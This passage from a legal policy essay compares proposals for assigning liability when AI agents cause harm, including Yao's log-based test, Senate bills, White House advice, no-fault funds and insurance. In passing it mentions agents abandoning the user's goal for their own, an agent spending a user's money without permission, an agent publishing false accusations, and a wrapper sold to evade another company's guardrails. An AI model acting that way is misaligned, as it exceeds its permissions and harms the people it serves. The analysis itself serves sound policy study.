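2. whether a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step;
3. whether the step was within the agent's declared abilities and permissions;
4. whether the step was high-risk (irreversible, legally significant, harmful to outsiders or beyond the user's normal environment) and went ahead without confirmation.

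If the agent pursued the user's goal in an unauthorised way, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. A client usually isn't liable for a contractor's methods, so he would generally place liability on whoever built or deployed the agent without proper limits. If the agent abandoned the user's goal for one of its own, he compares it to an employee on a "frolic", an outing unconnected with the job. In that case, he would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

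These comparisons don't show which of an agent's makers should be liable in its place, because a contractor or an employee on a frolic can be sued and an agent can't. Yao mostly treats "the developer" as one party. His test is more useful for separating the user's share of the loss from everyone else's than for dividing the rest between the scaffold developer and the model provider.

Yao's proposed standard of care is more specific about scaffolds. It would require confirmation before high-risk actions, honest signs of uncertainty, periodic checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Most of this is the scaffold developer's work. A user who knowingly switched on an autonomous mode would take a larger share of the blame, but the developer would still have to limit acts such as publishing false accusations. A court could hold poor records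 against the party in charge of logging. With OpenClaw that party may be hard to identify, because the developers decide what the software records and the operator keeps the files.

A log is also of little use if nobody can find the agent's operator. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would help with that. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says he introduced it on 21 July 2026. According to CyberScoop, it would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity and let users clearly grant or revoke its permissions. If such a law had covered free software run at home, Scott Shambaugh would not have had to wait for MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward.

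### Two bills from Senator Hawley

Republican Senator Josh Hawley has backed two bills with Democratic colleagues. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, which he and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Hawley's office, 2025). That would settle whether AI systems are products, which American courts have barely begun to decide.

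The bill defines an AI system broadly. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the definition covers any software that makes decisions, or helps someone make them, using algorithms or machine learning. A permission check is an algorithm that makes decisions, so even a framework with no model attached might qualify. The bill would then cover more software than the EU AI Act's definition probably does.

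Claimants could argue that a design was "manifestly unreasonable", as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains, or ask a court to infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. The first option fits the evasion feature in Case D well, and the second would help the owner of the records in Case C.

The bill also deals with defendants who can't pay. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, a deployer is liable if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. The National Law Review adds that the deployer can ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer were a volunteer with no money, a deployer that had modified the framework would have to stay in the case.

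Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, around the start of October 2026. It concerns hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that both operators and developers of agents could face civil and criminal liability. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards, according to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

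This would matter a great deal to the developer of a free penetration-testing framework, who knows that the software can hack. Under present law, the developer can argue that knowing in general that criminals might use it is not enough for liability. Under the bill, the dispute would be over safeguards, such as a check that the user has permission to test a network. A court would have to decide whether such a check is reasonable when anyone who downloads the code can delete it.

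### The White House's advice

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for federal AI legislation, including one against state laws that hold AI developers liable when somebody else uses their models to break the law. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, asks where a developer's duty to design a safe product ends and liability for users' conduct begins. She expects states to respond by passing narrow, specific safety rules, because a developer could argue that a broad duty to monitor users is really liability for what those users do.

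The recommendation has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. If Congress did, a scaffold developer would first have to argue that the shield covers people who have no models of their own. If that argument succeeded, the author in Case A would be safe from state-law claims over the fraud, a sensible result that present law mostly reaches already. The seller in Case D would claim the same shield, since the customer committed the extortion. Congress could prevent that by excluding anyone who promotes unlawful use or sells a way around another company's guardrails. The shield would not affect Case C, where nobody used the framework unlawfully.

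By autumn the administration was speaking more favorably of lawsuits. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". A government could consistently hold developers responsible for their own designs and protect them from claims over their customers' crimes, but the two statements don't settle who pays when a careless design makes a crime easier. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that some legal experts doubted existing law was strong enough for the administration's plan.

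### Safe harbours and no-fault funds

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, sorts policies into three kinds and favours combining them. The stick is ordinary liability. The carrot is a *safe harbour*, which gives a developer immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. The net is a *no-fault fund*, which compensates victims without anyone having to prove fault.

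A safe harbour addresses part of Ramakrishnan's concern, because a developer with immunity can look for dangers without collecting evidence against itself. It suits the company in Case B better than a volunteer, because the company can afford an audit. It also leaves the client whose file leaked with no claim unless a fund pays instead.

Funds are most useful when something goes wrong despite reasonable precautions. Haykel's example is Operator, an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards to prevent this. A fund could handle such claims for far less than a lawsuit costs.

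The way a fund collects its money determines whether it makes anyone more careful. In the earlier calculation for Case C, the framework had 500,000 users, and its agents made 150 destructive errors a year at an average cost of $3,000. Covering these would take $450,000 a year, or 90 cents a user. Switching confirmation on cuts the errors to 50 and the cost to 30 cents a user. If every user pays the same levy whichever framework they choose, nobody saves money by choosing a safer one. A levy of 90 cents with confirmation off and 30 cents with it on would give users a small reason to choose the safer setting. Model providers could collect the levy with their API bills, but users who run downloaded models would avoid it.

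### What each proposal would do in the four cases

The table assumes that courts or legislators apply each proposal to financial losses as well as injuries. Some supporters of these proposals would have to argue for that.

| Proposal | Case A: fraud with a free framework | Case B: leak by a hosted assistant | Case C: free framework, confirmation off | Case D: wrapper sold with guardrail evasion |
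|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for hosts and users (Porcaro) | Model host and fraudster pay | Hosts and subscriber pay | Model host and business pay; author escapes | Model host and extortionist pay |
| Wider negligence (Ramakrishnan) | Author took care and owes nothing | Easier claim against the company | Victim can reach a jury | Seller owes a duty over distress and lost money |
| Log-based test (Yao) | Fraudster responsible | Company at fault if nothing checked the recipient | Author at fault; business shares blame if it knew of the default | Extortionist responsible; test adds little about the seller |
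| AI LEAD Act | Fraudster liable for misuse | Company liable if the design was defective | Author exposed if a free framework counts as a product | Seller exposed for an unreasonable design |
| White House advice | Author shielded | No change | No change | Seller may claim the shield |
| Safe harbour (Haykel) | Author needs it least | Company immune if it meets the conditions | Depends on whether the conditions cover defaults | Seller should not qualify |
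| No-fault fund (Haykel) | Pays only if it covers deliberate crime | Pays the client | Pays the owner of the records | Pays only if it covers deliberate crime |

None of the liability proposals would make the author in Case A pay the pensioners, and the fraudster has probably spent the money. Only a model host, an insurer or a fund is likely to have enough to compensate them.

### The open-source objection

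People who publish free software object that new liability would most hurt the developers who gain least from their software. In the fund example, agents still make 50 errors a year with confirmation on, which cost $150,000. A commercial developer could recover that by charging each user 30 cents more. Under strict liability, the author of a free framework would owe the same $150,000 with no income to pay it from, despite having given the public a useful tool. Many authors would stop publishing, and the remaining frameworks would belong mostly to large companies.

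Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and dozens of other firms made a related argument in a letter that 葉 describes. They asked policymakers not to ban downloadable models, which they said strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts this. Both sides have commercial interests in the matter.

This is a convincing objection to strict liability for volunteers, but a much weaker one to negligence. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes account of the benefits that a risky activity gives to other people. A careful author owes nothing for the 50 remaining errors. In Case C, the law would require the author only to turn on by default a confirmation step they had already written. They wouldn't have to watch users, recall copies or give up the open-source licence.

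The reply doesn't fully deal with the cost of being sued. An author who would eventually win may run out of money long before the case ends. American law already protects some volunteers from this. Under the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, an unpaid volunteer for a non-profit is generally not personally liable for ordinary negligence in that work, though the organisation still can be. Volunteers who contribute to OpenClaw through its foundation may well qualify, but a programmer who publishes alone does not.

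Congress could extend similar protection to lone developers of non-commercial software who ship safe defaults and document known dangers. The protection should not cover recklessness, features built for wrongdoing, or companies that build the free code into their products. Victims would lose little, since few of these developers could pay a large judgment.

### Insurance

Insurance can cover a judgment that a small company can't pay. It can also reward safer design with lower premiums. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, caution that insurance is unlikely to do this without liability. A company that owes victims nothing has little reason to buy insurance, and insurers have little reason to study how the company's agents fail.

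Some insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. Others are selling policies made for AI. Yao notes that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with an audit of how safely they operate.

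In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Anat Lior, a law professor who studies AI insurance, doubts that AI cover will develop from exclusions, as insurance against cyberattacks did, because she thinks AI is too general a technology. The new exclusions count against her prediction, though insurers don't have to use Verisk's and a business can still shop around. She says the biggest legal gap is the lack of agreement on which liability rule applies. Insurers do find it hard to price a claim when nobody knows what a claimant would have to prove.

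Agents also tend to fail together, because most prominent ones run on models from three companies. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that sell wrappers, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a $100,000 claim in any year. The expected cost is $2,000 per company, so the insurer charges each one $2,800 to allow for expenses and profit, and collects $2.8 million. That should cover the claims in most years if the failures are independent. But if a faulty update to one model caused claims at 300 of the insured companies in the same week, the insurer would owe $30 million, more than ten times its premiums for the year. Insurers can cap what they pay for a single event, but then some victims go uncompensated.

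Scaffold developers can reduce the part of the risk that is specific to them. Yao suggests that insurers charge less for agents with confirmation steps and reliable logs. A company that added a recipient check to the assistant in Case B could then recover some of the cost through a lower premium, even if no customer asked for the check.

*Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American liability law and insurance, recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. A government could enforce this requirement against a business that runs agents around machinery or other people's money, much as it requires drivers to insure their cars, but could hardly enforce it against everyone who posts a framework online. In the warehouse example, a policy that covered the company's agents would pay the driver even though the volunteer had no money.
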